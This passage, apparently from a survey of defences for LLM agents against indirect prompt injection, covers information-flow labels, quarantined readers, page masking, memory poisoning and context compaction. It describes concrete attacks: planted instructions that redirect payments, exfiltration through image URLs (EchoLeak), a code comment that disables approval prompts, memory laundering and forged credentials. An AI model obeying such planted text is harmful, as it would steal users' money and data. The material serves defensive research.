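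This is partly because nobody can trace labels precisely through a language model. Costa and colleagues therefore label each response according to everything in the history. Biba's definition of an information transfer path was similarly cautious.

A monitor that waits for evidence of compromise has to recognise an attack from the text or the model's behaviour, and attackers can adapt to it. Narisetty and colleagues describe a detector, Attention Tracker, that separated attacks from ordinary text perfectly on standard benchmarks. It missed 69% of another set of attacks, and all of them when attackers adapted by adding only separator tokens. They also cite a study of twelve published defences, most of which were originally reported to stop almost every attack. Attackers who knew how the defences worked beat most of them more than 90% of the time. Waiting for the agent to misbehave is no better,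 because the first visible sign of compromise may be the payment itself.

One objection to demotion is that it restricts the agent even after harmless reading, as it does in the supplier example. The user specified the payment and the page was honest, but the invoice is still unpaid. Most pages contain no attack, so most of the payments this rule blocks would have been fine. Costa and colleagues accept that the basic planner has "a fundamental limitation", because one untrusted result restricts which tools the agent can use afterwards.

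The rarity of attacks is a poor guide to the risk, though, because attackers choose their targets. A criminal who wants to redirect payments will write to companies whose agents pay invoices. Paying a thief also does more harm than refusing a valid payment, because the money may be gone for good, while a refusal only takes up some of the user's time. The balance of harms would be different for an agent that only files notes, and the rule doesn't restrict that agent at all.

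Measuring exposure more finely is a better response to the objection. Costa and colleagues mention a method by Siddiqui and colleagues that identifies which messages influenced a response and then regenerates the response from those messages alone. In the supplier example, the model could produce the request to pay £480 from the user's message without the page. The new request would be trusted because the model had not seen the page when producing it, so the monitor would not have to determine whether the page was trustworthy.

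That doesn't help when the payment depends on untrusted text. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* considers an agent whose user tells it to pay the invoice in Bob's latest email. It compares four versions of the invoice, and the agent obeys each one:

1. an ordinary invoice
2. one with an added instruction to change the payee to Mallory
3. one with an added instruction to pay Mallory £1,000 as well
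4. one with an added instruction to delete Bob's email afterwards

The paper compares the agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan and never obeys instructions in untrusted content. An invoice counts as an attack only if it makes the agent do something the reference agent could never do. By this standard, the third and fourth invoices are attacks, because the reference agent never pays twice and never deletes anything for this task. The second invoice is not an attack, because its writer could have put Mallory's name in the payee field and the reference agent would have paid her too.

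The basic planner refuses all four payments because each one comes after the agent has read the email. It stops the second invoice, which the paper's standard lets through, but also the first, which the user wanted the agent to pay. So the objection is right that demotion blocks legitimate actions, and this problem is worst for jobs like this one, where the purpose is to read untrusted text. But the ordinary and fraudulent invoices look the same given the information the monitor has, so it doesn't follow that the monitor should wait for proof of an attack.

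### What a demoted agent can still do

A demoted agent can still mislead its user. Suppose the supplier's page includes the sentence "leading experts regard us as the most reliable supplier in the country", and the agent's note recommends the supplier as a result. Saving the note is an allowed action, so the monitor has nothing to refuse. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* calls the missing property *judgment integrity*. Let q be the user's request, d the untrusted data and J(q, d) the agent's decision. If δ is added text that should make no difference to the correct answer, judgment integrity requires

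J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d)

where d ⊕ δ is the data with the added text. The paper finds that defences based on controlling tool calls don't enforce this, because they restrict what an agent does and not how it reasons. Even judgment integrity would not cover a plain lie. If the supplier gives a delivery time of two days when the real figure is ten, the added text does change the answer that a careful reader of the page would give.

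The basic planner also labels its final answer, so the user's screen could show a warning that the note comes from an untrusted source. But if the user trusts the note and places an order, the page influences the order through the user, and no monitor lowers the user's integrity level.

An agent can also do harm through tools it may still use after its conversation becomes untrusted. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* models a vulnerability in GitHub Copilot (CVE-2025-53773) in which an attacker used a code comment to instruct the agent to stop asking the user for approval and then execute a command. A coding agent has to edit files after reading other people's code, so its designers may well classify file editing as not consequential. A demoted agent could then still edit the settings file that controls approval. Biba's rule avoids this because it assigns levels to objects, so it can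 allow edits to ordinary source files and refuse edits to the settings, even when the same tool makes both. To make that distinction, a rule that classifies tools as consequential or harmless must also check their arguments.

A tool may be malicious. The monitor decides whether the agent may call a tool, but it doesn't control what the tool does. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* gives the example of an image generator with hidden code that steals the user's login key. It also reports that a campaign called ClawHavoc planted more than 1,000 malicious add-ons in a public collection for the agent OpenClaw. Demotion doesn't prevent this, since the agent could have good reasons to call the image generator in a fully trusted conversation.

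### Secrets in a web request

A demoted agent can also leak secrets, because fetching a page sends information as well as receiving it. The website's owner sees the address the agent requests. If a planted instruction tells the agent to add the user's account balance to the end of the address, the fetch delivers the balance to the attacker. The integrity rule could prevent this if it treated every fetch as consequential, but then the agent could not open a second page after reading the first.

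FIDES, like Biba, separates confidentiality from integrity, and it has a second rule for confidentiality. The confidentiality part of a label is the set of people who may read the data. When the agent combines data from two sources, only people in both sets may read the result. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one file and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of the two. A tool call may send data through a channel only if everyone who can read the channel is allowed to read the data.

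This rule would block the request with the balance in its address, because the site's owner is not allowed to know the balance. Like demotion, the rule also restricts what the agent can do later. The basic planner gives every argument the label of the whole history, so once an agent has looked up the balance, it cannot request any outside web page, even one whose address is unrelated to the balance.

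Costa and colleagues note that the confidentiality rule alone doesn't stop prompt injection and only limits what an attack can reveal. The integrity rule alone still allows the agent to send secrets out during a trusted conversation, which they think is reasonable because the agent can then be assumed to act as the user intended.

An agent's answers can also leak data, so it matters whether the monitor checks them. In an attack called EchoLeak, an email told Microsoft 365 Copilot to put the user's data in the web address of an image in its answer. The user's software fetched the image automatically, which sent the data to the attacker without the agent having to call a tool. By default, Costa and colleagues treat answers to the user as harmless and check the policy only before tool calls, so their check would miss EchoLeak. They point out that a designer can run the check after every action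 the planner chooses, including a final answer.

Taint tracking also leaves a smaller leak. Someone who can see which tools an agent calls, and in what order, may learn a little about the data behind those choices. For example, if an agent orders more stock only when the balance is high, an order reveals that the balance is high. Closing this leak completely would mean forbidding almost any call with visible effects after the agent had read anything secret, which Costa and colleagues judged too restrictive.

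### Labels that are wrong at the source

All of this depends on labels that someone assigned before the agent started. FIDES normally treats the user's messages as trusted. If a user copies a stranger's email into the chat, FIDES treats the email as trusted too, and the conversation keeps its integrity level. Narisetty and colleagues point out this failure and add that the deployed form of FIDES treats a missing label as trusted. Treating it as untrusted would be safer, but each missing label would then demote an agent for no reason.

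GitHub's labels show how hard it is to choose good labels from the facts a computer has. Everything in a private repository counts as "approved", presumably because only people with access can post there. An employee who pastes a customer's complaint into a private issue therefore raises the customer's text to "approved". Merged code gets the highest level, whoever wrote it, and so does any instruction in a code comment that the reviewer overlooked. Maintainers can block particular users, but the proxy that filters data for setup steps, before the agent starts, doesn't apply the block list.

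The model needs a label too. Costa and colleagues assume that the model, the developer's instructions and the tool descriptions are all trusted. But developers train language models largely on text from the public web. If Biba's rules applied to training, and the model's weights were an object that every conversation observes, no conversation would start above the level of a web page. Treating the model as trusted is therefore a judgement that someone has made from outside the system, like the initial verification that MITRE's report required for every program.

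## Can an agent use a web page without its planner reading it?

An agent can use a web page without its planner reading it if the agent's next step doesn't depend on what the page contains. The surrounding software fetches the page and passes the text straight to whichever tool needs it, without adding it to the planner's context. The planner stays trusted, as under strict integrity, and the user still gets something from the page. If the next step does depend on the text, the planner needs an answer about it, and that answer gives the page's author some influence over the agent.

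Wu, Cecchetti and Xiao (2024), in *System-Level Defense against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, described an early design of this kind. Their planner writes steps such as "summarise the output of step 1", and a separate executor carries them out. A monitor stores each result and lets the planner load only the trusted parts. For anything else, the planner has just a reference to the step that produced it. They proved that untrusted data cannot affect the plan. If two collections of information Q₁ and Q₂ differ only in their untrusted contents, then for every request q and plan π,

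Pr[π | q, Q₁] = Pr[π | q, Q₂]

Costa and colleagues object that the working version still lets untrusted data influence plans indirectly. Failed steps are one possible route, because the planner writes a new step whenever the executor cannot complete one. An outsider whose file makes a step fail can therefore change the plan.

### A name in place of the text

The full version of FIDES, Microsoft's planner, avoids demotion by hiding text that would cause it. Here ℓ ⊑ ℓ′ means that data labelled ℓ is at least as trusted as data labelled ℓ′. When a tool returns a result v with label ℓ to a conversation with label ℓ_σ, the planner works as follows:

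1. It checks whether ℓ ⊑ ℓ_σ. If so, the result would not lower the conversation's level.
2. If not, it stores v and its label in memory under a new name x, and adds only x to the history.
3. If an acceptable result is a list or a record, the planner repeats the check for each item inside. The model might then see an email's timestamp, but only names for its subject and body.
4. The conversation keeps its label. The model chooses the next tool call and may use x as an argument.
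5. Before the call, the planner replaces x with the stored value and its label. The loop checks the call against the policy and runs the tool.

A call and its arguments can therefore have different labels. A policy for sending messages can require the call and the recipient to come from a trusted context, but allow untrusted text in the message.

This solves the supplier task from the previous section, where the basic planner left the invoice unpaid and strict integrity left the user without the delivery times. With hidden variables, the agent can save the note and pay the invoice:

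| Step | What the tool receives | What the planner sees |
|---|---|---|
| fetch the supplier's page | the address | #page |
| ask the quarantined model for the delivery times | the page's text | #times |
| save a note | the delivery times | #saved |
| pay £480 | the amount and account number from the user's message | a confirmation |

The quarantined model is a second model that has no tools and reads untrusted text for the planner. Costa and colleagues took the idea from the programmer Simon Willison, who proposed it in 2023. Even the confirmation that the note exists is untrusted, because FIDES labels a tool's result according to the arguments the tool was given. The planner therefore doesn't find out whether the save worked.

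The amount of hidden text can still influence the planner. In one of Costa and colleagues' examples, a user asks the agent to find the Slack channel with the fewest messages and add Alice to it. FIDES hides the channel names and messages, but the planner can count the messages in each channel and picks an empty one. Anyone who can post to a channel could change that choice.

### Three email tasks

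Costa and colleagues use three tasks to show what an agent can do when content is hidden from its planner. They require the model to choose each tool call using only trusted inputs.

| Task | What the planner needs |
|---|---|
| send the top three emails to someone on Slack | variables |
| summarise the top three emails and send the summary | variables and a quarantined model |
| create a calendar event if any of the emails requests a meeting | variables, a quarantined model and an answer that the planner can read |

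For the first task, the planner calls the email tool and passes #read_emails_0 to the Slack tool. For the summary, it has the quarantined model read #read_emails_0 and passes on the resulting variable. Instructions in an email could still lead the quarantined model to write an empty summary, but they could not add a recipient or trigger another call.

The meeting task differs because the correct sequence of calls depends on the emails. Let D be the set of possible states of the data, and let S(d) be the set of sequences of tool calls and final answers that solve a task when the data is d. Costa and colleagues call a task *data independent* if one sequence works in every case:

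⋂ S(d) ≠ ∅, taken over all d in D

Forwarding and summarising pass this test. The meeting task fails it because whether to create an event depends on the inbox's contents. In the AgentDojo benchmark, Costa and colleagues found that 5% of office tasks and over 40% of the banking and Slack tasks depended on data in this way.

Some of the four invoices from the previous section also become safer. Suppose the planner has the quarantined model extract the payee and the amount, then makes one payment using those variables. The ordinary invoice gets paid. The invoice with an instruction to change the payee may still send the money to Mallory. But the other two cannot add a second payment or delete Bob's email, because the planner never reads them. This is close to the distinction that *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* makes between an attack and something an invoice's author could have achieved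 anyway.

The payment goes through only because the policy is lenient. When Costa and colleagues tested FIDES, their rule for sending money checked the label of the call but not the labels of its arguments. In Biba's terms, this protects the planner but not the account, because an information transfer path still runs from the invoice to the account record. Requiring trusted arguments as well would close the path, but it would also block ordinary invoices.

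### Getting an answer back

Biba's axioms show why the meeting task is harder. Suppose the planner p is at level H (trusted), and the quarantined reader r, the page w and an object a that holds the reader's answer are at level L (untrusted).

| Access | Strict integrity | Low-water-mark | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| p invokes r | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| r observes w | allowed | allowed | allowed |
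| r modifies a | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| p observes a | refused | allowed, p drops to L | allowed |

A trusted planner may start a less trusted reader, but it may not accept the reader's answer. A3.7 lets the reader write only at L, so it cannot leave the answer at H, and A3.8 stops it from invoking the planner. The reader is in the same position as the demoted helper that could not return control to its caller.

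Even a yes-or-no answer about the page can violate the axioms, because the MITRE report counts any test of information that affects the subject's resulting state as an observation. An agent that acts on such an answer and stays trusted therefore needs an exception to strict integrity.

FIDES makes the exception depend on how much the answer can carry. The planner specifies a type for the reply, such as a yes or no (a *Boolean*), a choice from a fixed list or free text. *Constrained decoding* then restricts the words the quarantined model can generate, so that the reply has to fit. FIDES orders the types by capacity,

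Boolean ⊑ choice from a list ⊑ free text

and adds the type to the label. A reply with k possible values carries at most log₂ k bits, so a Boolean carries one bit and a choice among eight options carries three. Free text has no fixed limit.

For the meeting task, the planner has the quarantined model check whether any email requests a meeting, then reads the Boolean result. If it is true, the planner has the quarantined model put the details in another variable for the calendar tool. The Boolean is still labelled untrusted, but a policy may allow an untrusted Boolean where it would block untrusted text. This amounts to the ring policy for one bit, since the planner reads low-integrity data without lowering its own integrity level.

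A single yes or no cannot hold an instruction such as "forward all files to this address", which is the argument for the exception. But twenty Booleans can take about a million combinations of values, and a planner that asked for a word letter by letter could rebuild the hidden text. In *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026) use a similar reader for web pages, but their planner may ask about each hidden element at most five times per task, and a list may have at most ten options. Five choices from ten-option lists allow 10⁵ combinations, or about 17 bits. Whole numbers could carry more, because the planner sets the permitted range.

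### What an attacker can do with one bit

An attacker who controls a Boolean can choose between two actions that the planner has already prepared, so the harm depends on what those actions are. In an example from Costa and colleagues, a user wants to book a named Paris hotel for fixed dates if its rating is above 4. The quarantined model reads the reviews, the planner receives only the word "true", and the agent makes the booking. A planted review could cause a booking at a poor hotel, but it couldn't change the hotel or the dates.

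The risk is greater when the planner uses yes-or-no answers to identify something. Nikolić and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 look for attacks on the code-hosting site GitLab, on the assumption that an attacker could dictate every reply from the reader. Most of the attacks it found only stopped the agent from finishing its work, but two were security problems:

- A user asks the agent to invite Marko to the "dotfiles" project. The planner goes down a list of hidden project names, asks whether each one is "dotfiles" and stops at the first yes. If an attacker's project comes earlier in the list and its name makes the reader say yes, Marko gets access to the wrong project.
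- A user asks the agent to add stefan01 to a project. An attacker has registered the name stefan_i_am_the_right_person, which appears in the same search results. If the reader accepts it, the attacker joins the project.

Both attacks require the attacker to guess the task in advance and fit a persuasive message into a name. Nikolić and colleagues suggest asking about all the candidates at once and treating more than one yes as a sign of tampering.

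*Relativising Integrity and Robustness* gives an example in which a quarantined model's one-bit answer releases a customer's private data. A support agent has a customer's credential and order details, and it receives an email from someone claiming to be that customer. It gives the quarantined model the email and the credential, asks whether the email contains the credential, and replies with the order details if the answer is yes. An attacker who doesn't know the credential can get a yes by writing "you have verified me", and the same email then works for every customer.

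Something similar happened in Tensor Trust, an online game in which players protected accounts with prompts containing secret access codes. Entering "[correct password]" got past 43 defences, which used 36 different codes. These cases were selected, so they don't show how often such an attack works, but they show that a model may accept a description of a password in place of the password.

The remedy is to have the model only extract whatever credential the email contains, without seeing the real one, and have ordinary code compare the two. The attacker then has to know the real credential to pass the check. The model's reply is now longer than one bit, yet the agent is safer, so the number of bits alone is a poor measure of risk. A policy also has to account for what each answer will cause the agent to do.

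### Pages with many authors

FIDES is designed for tools that return separate fields, which it can label. A browser gives the agent a whole page, which can mix a shop's buttons with customers' reviews and other companies' advertisements. A browser action also reveals less about its effect than a call to a payment tool does. Clicking element 101 might place an order, answer a reviewer or reset a password, and the agent has to look at the page to find out which.

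Browsers represent a page as a tree called the *Document Object Model* (DOM). The whole page is the root, a section for reviews is a branch, and each review is a smaller branch within it. Villa, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Prismata*, use this tree to label pages without help from their owners. Suppose Alice asks her agent to order a bow tie, and Eve has written a review that tells the agent to reset Alice's password. Prismata processes the page in four stages:

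1. A language model that reads only Alice's request decides which sources the task needs. The possible sources are the site's developers, its users, sellers that the site hosts, and outside parties such as advertisers.
2. Another model works down the tree from the root and labels each element by its source. It sees the element and its ancestors but no siblings or children. Once it reaches a sign of untrusted content, such as the heading "Reviews", everything inside that branch gets the untrusted label without further checks.
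3. For each button, link or form field, a model reads the path from the root to that element and decides whether the task requires it.
4. Ordinary code removes content that the task doesn't need and makes other untrusted content read-only. It also rejects any attempt to use a blocked element.

Villa and colleagues call the second stage *Biba parsing*. A label can never be more trusted than its parent's:

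label(child) ≤ label(parent)

Under this rule, an attacker who controls one review can influence the labels inside that review, but not the labels on the account settings elsewhere on the page. Biba had used the same rule for directories on Multics.

What the agent may do with an element e is the lesser of what the two labelling stages permit:

cap(e) = min(cap_gate(e), cap_Biba(e))

Eve's review is not on the path to the password button, so the model that labels the button never reads the review. If a button sits inside untrusted content, Prismata relies on a heading or similar cue higher up the path. It offers no guarantee when an attacker's text is on the path to a button and no cue comes before that text. The labelling model then reads the attacker's text before assigning that text a trust level, which strict integrity would forbid.

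Prismata also departs from strict integrity when a task needs untrusted text. If Alice asks for the best-reviewed bow tie, the agent reads the reviews and can still use every button the task requires. Eve could no longer get the password reset, but she might get the agent to buy the wrong product. Villa and colleagues leave such attacks out of scope and compare them to fake reviews written for people.

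### How many paths stay unprotected

Villa and colleagues surveyed 5,664 pages to find out how often the dangerous arrangement occurs. Half came from 2,832 popular domains and half from Mind2Web, a collection of recorded browsing tasks. Language models marked the untrusted content and any cue that preceded it.

| | Number | Share of all paths |
|---|---|---|
| Paths to untrusted content | 90,408 | 100% |
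| with something to click or fill in below that content | 1,086 | 1.2% |
| and no earlier cue | 94 | 0.10% |
| excluding ordinary links | 15 | 0.017% |

The last row assumes that sites follow the common web design rule that opening a link never changes anything. If they do, an attacker gains little from a link within the site, which leaves 15 controls, such as buttons and input fields.

The percentages look small partly because most untrusted content is plain text with nothing to click. Of the 1,086 paths where an attacker could reach a control, 94 (8.7%) had no cue. These unprotected paths could be on as many as 94 of the 5,664 pages (1.7%), and an attacker can search for such a page. The survey also counts a path as protected if a cue exists, even if Prismata's model would misinterpret it.

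Villa and colleagues checked the labelling separately on 20 pages, which took a human expert about 20 hours to label. The expert would have allowed 98.7% of the elements that GPT-5.4-nano let through, but the model also blocked about 17% of the elements that the expert would have allowed. An average is a poor guide to the worst case, since mislabelling a single critical button may be enough for an attack.

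They then tested Prismata with an agent based on GPT-5.4-mini in WebArena, a set of realistic websites for experiments. The attacks used pop-ups to offer the agent a shortcut, announce that the task was complete or tell it to ignore its instructions. An attack succeeded if the agent interacted with the malicious content.

| Attack | Success without Prismata | Success with Prismata |
|---|---|---|
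| Shortcut | 63.9% | 2.1% |
| False completion | 92.5% | 0.0% |
| Ignore instructions | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 85.5% | 0.7% |

When there were pop-ups, the agent completed 23.0% of its tasks with Prismata and 4.5% without it. When there was no attack, Prismata reduced completion from 29.9% to 26.6%. In a run of 20 tasks, it raised the model cost from $1.11 to $1.62 and the total model request time from about 1,650 seconds to about 4,130.

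These attacks suit Prismata because the pop-ups imitate advertisements, which it can delete while seldom removing anything a task needs. A harder test would put the attack in a review that the agent has to read. Villa and colleagues also used WASP, a benchmark with attacks planted in user content, but only one of its 42 attempts in full runs succeeded without Prismata, so the test shows little about the defence.

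### Hiding the strangers' text

Untrusted Content Masking, by Nikolić and colleagues, stays closer to strict integrity. The site's owner marks the elements that contain other people's text or images, and a script covers each one with a placeholder such as "id: merchant-name:3". The agent sees the page's layout and the owner's text. It can click on a placeholder, but to learn what is underneath, it has to question a quarantined model, which replies with a Boolean, a number, a date or a choice from a list.

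Marking a site's untrusted regions takes little work. Between 15 and 30 rules per site covered all the regions that Nikolić and colleagues found on GitLab, Reddit and Booking.com. On ten websites they built, agents completed about as many tasks with the masks as without them. The typical cost rose by between 5% and 84%, depending on the agent and the type of task, but about 15% of tasks became cheaper, perhaps because the screen was less cluttered.

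Restricted replies don't work for every task. Of 41 types of task on GitLab, four required free text, such as the name of a project's most active contributor. In those cases the agent can ask for a written answer, but the user must approve it before the agent sees it, so the user becomes responsible for spotting an attack.

Nikolić and colleagues also used WASP, but they strengthened its attacks because the originals no longer worked on recent models. In their version, the agent has to read a GitLab issue and post one of two comments, depending on whether the issue mentions critical data loss. The issue also contains an instruction to do something harmful, such as deleting the project. The attacks succeeded 17% of the time against an undefended Claude Sonnet 4, 8% when its prompt included a warning, and never against the masks. The attacker could presumably still have influenced which comment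 the agent posted.

The guarantee depends on complete labels. When Nikolić and colleagues left the issue's description unmasked, 6% of the attacks succeeded, about the same as with the warning alone. For sites whose owners provide no labels, they had a language model write the masking rules after software had replaced the page's text with its length. An attacker's words therefore cannot mislead the model, but it can still make mistakes. It missed almost none of the types of untrusted element on Reddit, about 7% on Booking.com and about 10% on GitLab. At these error rates, automatic masking reduces the risk but cannot support a guarantee.

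The two systems compare as follows:

| | Prismata | Untrusted Content Masking |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the labels | a model | the site's owner, or a model |
| What the labelling model reads | each element and its ancestors, including their text | the page's structure without its text |
| Untrusted text that the task needs | the agent reads it | the agent gets restricted answers about it |
| Buttons that the task doesn't need | blocked | available |
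| What an attacker can still do | misuse the buttons that the task needs, or exploit a path with no cue | give false answers, or exploit a missing label |

Prismata limits what a misled agent can do, and masking makes the agent harder to mislead, so a browser could combine them. It could block unneeded buttons and have a quarantined model read any reviews the task requires. Villa and colleagues suggest something similar as future work for tasks that need every kind of content.

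But both systems trust the site's owner. If the supplier put hidden instructions in its page, Prismata would label them as the developer's text, and masking would not hide them. Nikolić and colleagues propose using their system on a list of trusted sites, and note that 3,000 domains receive half of all internet traffic. For an unknown site, the safer choice is to treat the whole page as untrusted, as FIDES can, and store all of it in a variable. The planner then can't see the buttons, so it can get information from the page but can't navigate the site.

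## How can a demoted agent regain the right to act?

A demoted agent can regain the right to act if the surrounding software starts a new conversation that contains nothing from the untrusted page. A trusted party can also *endorse* the page, which means deciding to treat it as trusted, so that reading it no longer causes a demotion. Approving a single action lets that action through but leaves the agent demoted.

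### Starting again with a clean context

Biba's only remedy for a demotion was to reinitialise the subject. For an agent, this means starting a fresh context that has never contained the page that demoted it. Starting that context with even one untrusted message would demote the agent again.

In the supplier example, the agent read the delivery times, saved a note and could no longer pay the £480 invoice. The software could open a new conversation with the user's original message, which includes the amount and the account number. But the user also asked for the delivery times in that message, so the new agent may fetch the page again and lose the right to pay. The old agent cannot tell the new one that only the payment remains, because anything it writes is now untrusted. It is safer to divide the job before the agent reads anything, with one conversation for the page and another for the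 payment.

Whether a restart restores trust also depends on who decides to restart. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) defines a small programming language for agents in which every value and every conversation has a label. Its *clear* operation empties the conversation and gives it the label of whatever led to the clearing. The conversation therefore becomes trusted again if trusted code clears it after every page, but stays untrusted if the demoted model's own output triggers the clearing.

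This strictness is justified even though none of the page's text survives. Suppose the user had told the agent not to pay until Friday. If a page could make the agent forget that instruction and carry on as a trusted agent, the page could change when the agent pays.

The language also has a *fork* operation, which runs part of the work in a copy of the conversation and then restores the original. The copy can read the page for the original, much as a quarantined model does for a planner, and the original's integrity level drops only if it reads the result.

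### Notes that outlive the restart

A restart fails if the page's text returns without its low label. Many agents save notes for later conversations in a long-term memory. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) gives the example of a web page that tells the agent to send the customer list to a certain address whenever someone mentions backups. The agent saves a note about the page in its own words. Weeks later, the user asks about backups in a new conversation. The agent finds what looks like its own harmless note and sends the list to the attacker.

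Louck calls this *laundering* and describes two other forms. A trusted tool may repeat text an attacker supplied, or an attacker may plant several items that appear to confirm one another.

Louck's rule is to record an item's origin when the agent saves it, based on the channel it came through, not its content. As in FIDES, anything derived from an untrusted item, such as a reworded note or a tool's output, inherits its low label. An untrusted memory may still inform an answer, but it may not by itself determine who receives a payment or a file.

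Louck tested this on eight models. Laundering attacks succeeded 68% of the time without a defence, and just as often when a defence scored each memory by its content. None succeeded under the origin rule, but that follows almost directly from the rule, since the test counted only actions that the rule forbids. The failure of content checks is more informative. In a smaller test, Louck had a model rate how malicious each memory looked. A threshold strict enough to stop every attack also stopped every legitimate action. Of the tested thresholds that allowed every legitimate action, the strictest let 26% of the attacks through.

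*SAFE-Mem* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar rule to single statements, which it calls claims. A claim that a model extracts from its context takes the lowest authority of anything in that context, and so do the agent's own answers when they go into memory. Only an explicit request from the user to remember something can raise a claim's authority.

SAFE-Mem has five levels, which are description, attribute, preference, rule and permission. Each claim c has a kind κ(c), which is what the claim purports to be, and an authority α(c), which is the most that its source can establish. Its effective level is the lower of the two:

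λ(c) = min(κ(c), α(c))

Suppose the supplier's page includes a claim that the user's company has approved the supplier for all orders. This claim is classed as a permission, but a web page has authority only for descriptions. The agent may later report what was on the page, but may not treat it as the company's decision. For each new request, a model given only the request sets the level the answer needs, and the software withholds any claim below that level. This resembles strict integrity with a level chosen separately for each request.

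On MPBench, a benchmark of attacks on agents' memories, SAFE-Mem reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 49.8% to 6.2% with GPT-4o-mini and from 26.7% to 2.6% with GPT-5.6-terra. Li, Kang and colleagues also tested a version of Louck's method that withheld every memory derived from outside content. It stopped slightly more attacks on GPT-4o-mini, but the agent could recall only 9.6% of what users had explicitly asked it to remember, compared with about 86% under SAFE-Mem. Most of those requests had reached the agent together with outside content, so they received the low label too.

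The comparison is a little unfair to Louck, whose own rule restricts actions but not answers. A version that restricted only security-relevant values let 39.4% of attacks succeed, but the benchmark also counts answers that merely endorse a planted claim as successful attacks.

Actions can also carry untrusted information forward. *Trident* (2026) describes a design that separates the planner from the model that reads data. If the agent pays an amount taken from an untrusted invoice, the account's balance becomes untrusted. Otherwise the agent could work out the amount from the balance in a later conversation and treat it as trusted. Because each new balance depends on the last, one such payment could leave the balance untrusted for a long time. Biba predicted this kind of gradual decline when he rejected lowering the integrity levels of objects.

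### A summary in the user's place

Long conversations have a similar problem. When a conversation nears the limit of what the model can take in, the software has a model summarise the earlier turns and continues from the summary. This is called *compaction*. If the agent has read an untrusted page during the conversation, the summary should be treated as untrusted too.

In *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, and every time the software inserted the summary as a message from the user. A monitor that trusts user messages would treat the conversation as trusted again, even though it still contains the web page's content.

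They studied what this does to Progent, a defence that reads the user's request before any tool runs and writes a policy listing the permitted actions. In one of their examples, a user asks how much they spent in March, and one of the transactions contains an instruction to pay an attacker. Progent blocks the payment because the user only asked a question. After compaction, the summary lists the blocked payment as unfinished work. Progent treats this as the user's request and writes a new policy that permits one transfer to the attacker.

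The planted text can be plain data instead of an instruction. In another test, the user gave the landlord's account number and asked what a notice said. An attacker had written the notice, which gave a different account number. After compaction, the user asked the agent to pay the rent. Policies written from the summary permitted payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases when one model wrote them and 59% when another did. Policies written from the user's own words never permitted that payment.

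Fei and colleagues proved that a better summary cannot fully solve this. Consider a system that sees only text, with no separate record of who wrote which part. Let p_L be the probability that it permits a payment to the account in a genuine record, and p_A the probability when an attacker wrote the record. Then

p_L − p_A ≤ TV(P_L, P_A)

where P_L and P_A are the distributions of everything the system reads in the two cases. TV is their total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any set of texts. If the attacker imitates a genuine notice perfectly, the distance is zero, and the system permits the forged account exactly as often as a genuine one.

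The collected summaries fit this result. When the attacker's account came from an injected instruction and remained in the summary, two recent models flagged it as suspicious in 219 of 220 cases. They seldom flagged the account when it appeared as ordinary data.

Their remedy is to give the agent and Progent different inputs. The agent continues from the summary, while Progent receives only the user's own messages:

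1. When a user message arrives, the software attaches a cryptographic tag that an attacker cannot forge.
2. At compaction, it copies the tagged messages word for word.
3. Before Progent writes a policy, a gate checks every tag, the order of the messages and that none is missing.
4. If a check fails, Progent's policy permits no tool call at all.

The order and completeness checks prevent an attacker from repeating an old request or leaving out a later cancellation. In 40 attacked runs, seven of the attackers' actions succeeded when the summary took the user's place, and none succeeded when the agent read the summary but Progent's input came through the gate.

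The gate lets a demoted agent act only within a policy that a separate component wrote from trusted text, and the conversation stays untrusted. Like FIDES, the gate treats anything the user pastes into a message as trusted. If the user asks the agent to pay whatever account the notice gives, the theorem still applies unless someone authenticates the notice's source.

OpenAI has adopted a simpler version of the idea in Codex. Since 15 October 2026, the component that reviews the agent's actions has attributed summaries to the assistant instead of the user. When Fei and colleagues rewrote a summary to say falsely that the user had requested a payment, the earlier version of the reviewer approved the payment in 5 of 33 attempts and the later version in none.

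### Endorsing the data or approving the action

Some jobs require the agent to act on what it has read, so a clean restart is no help. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, consider an email with a to-do list of ten items, each of which requires a consequential action. The email is harmless, but its label is untrusted. They built an agent called Prudentia on top of FIDES and gave it two ways to proceed:

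- It can ask the user to endorse the email before reading it. The software then relabels the email as trusted, the conversation keeps its level, and the agent carries out all ten items without asking again.
- It can read the email without endorsement. The conversation becomes untrusted, and the user has to approve each of the ten actions.

In Biba's terms, endorsement raises the level of the object, so observing it no longer lowers the subject. Approval leaves both labels low and makes an exception to the rule against writing up for one action. Which needs fewer interruptions depends on how many consequential actions follow:

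| Consequential actions after reading | Requests with endorsement | Requests with approval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 |

Prudentia has to choose before it knows what the email contains, so it first writes a plan explaining why it needs to read the text and listing the tool calls it expects to make. If it reads one item without endorsement, the software reveals all the other hidden items, since the conversation's integrity level has already dropped.

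Endorsement is riskier if the user misses something. Suppose the seventh item on the list includes an instruction, in tiny or invisible type, to forward the user's contracts to an outside address. Once the user endorses the email, the agent may follow that instruction with full rights and without asking again. The user has to judge everything the text might make a language model do, which is difficult even when all the text is visible.

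With approval, the user answers an easier question, such as whether to send this file to this address. But after nine harmless requests, the user may approve the tenth without reading it. Kolluri and colleagues call this *confirmation fatigue*. They assume in their experiments that users always spot a harmful action, so their results don't show which kind of mistake is more common.

In Prudentia, the software decides when to ask the user, so an attacker cannot suppress the question. An attacker may still influence what the user sees when answering. Kolluri and colleagues leave the design of these prompts to future work, but suggest showing the labels and the source of the data. It would also help to show the exact text the model will receive, including anything the email program hides, and to endorse only that copy.

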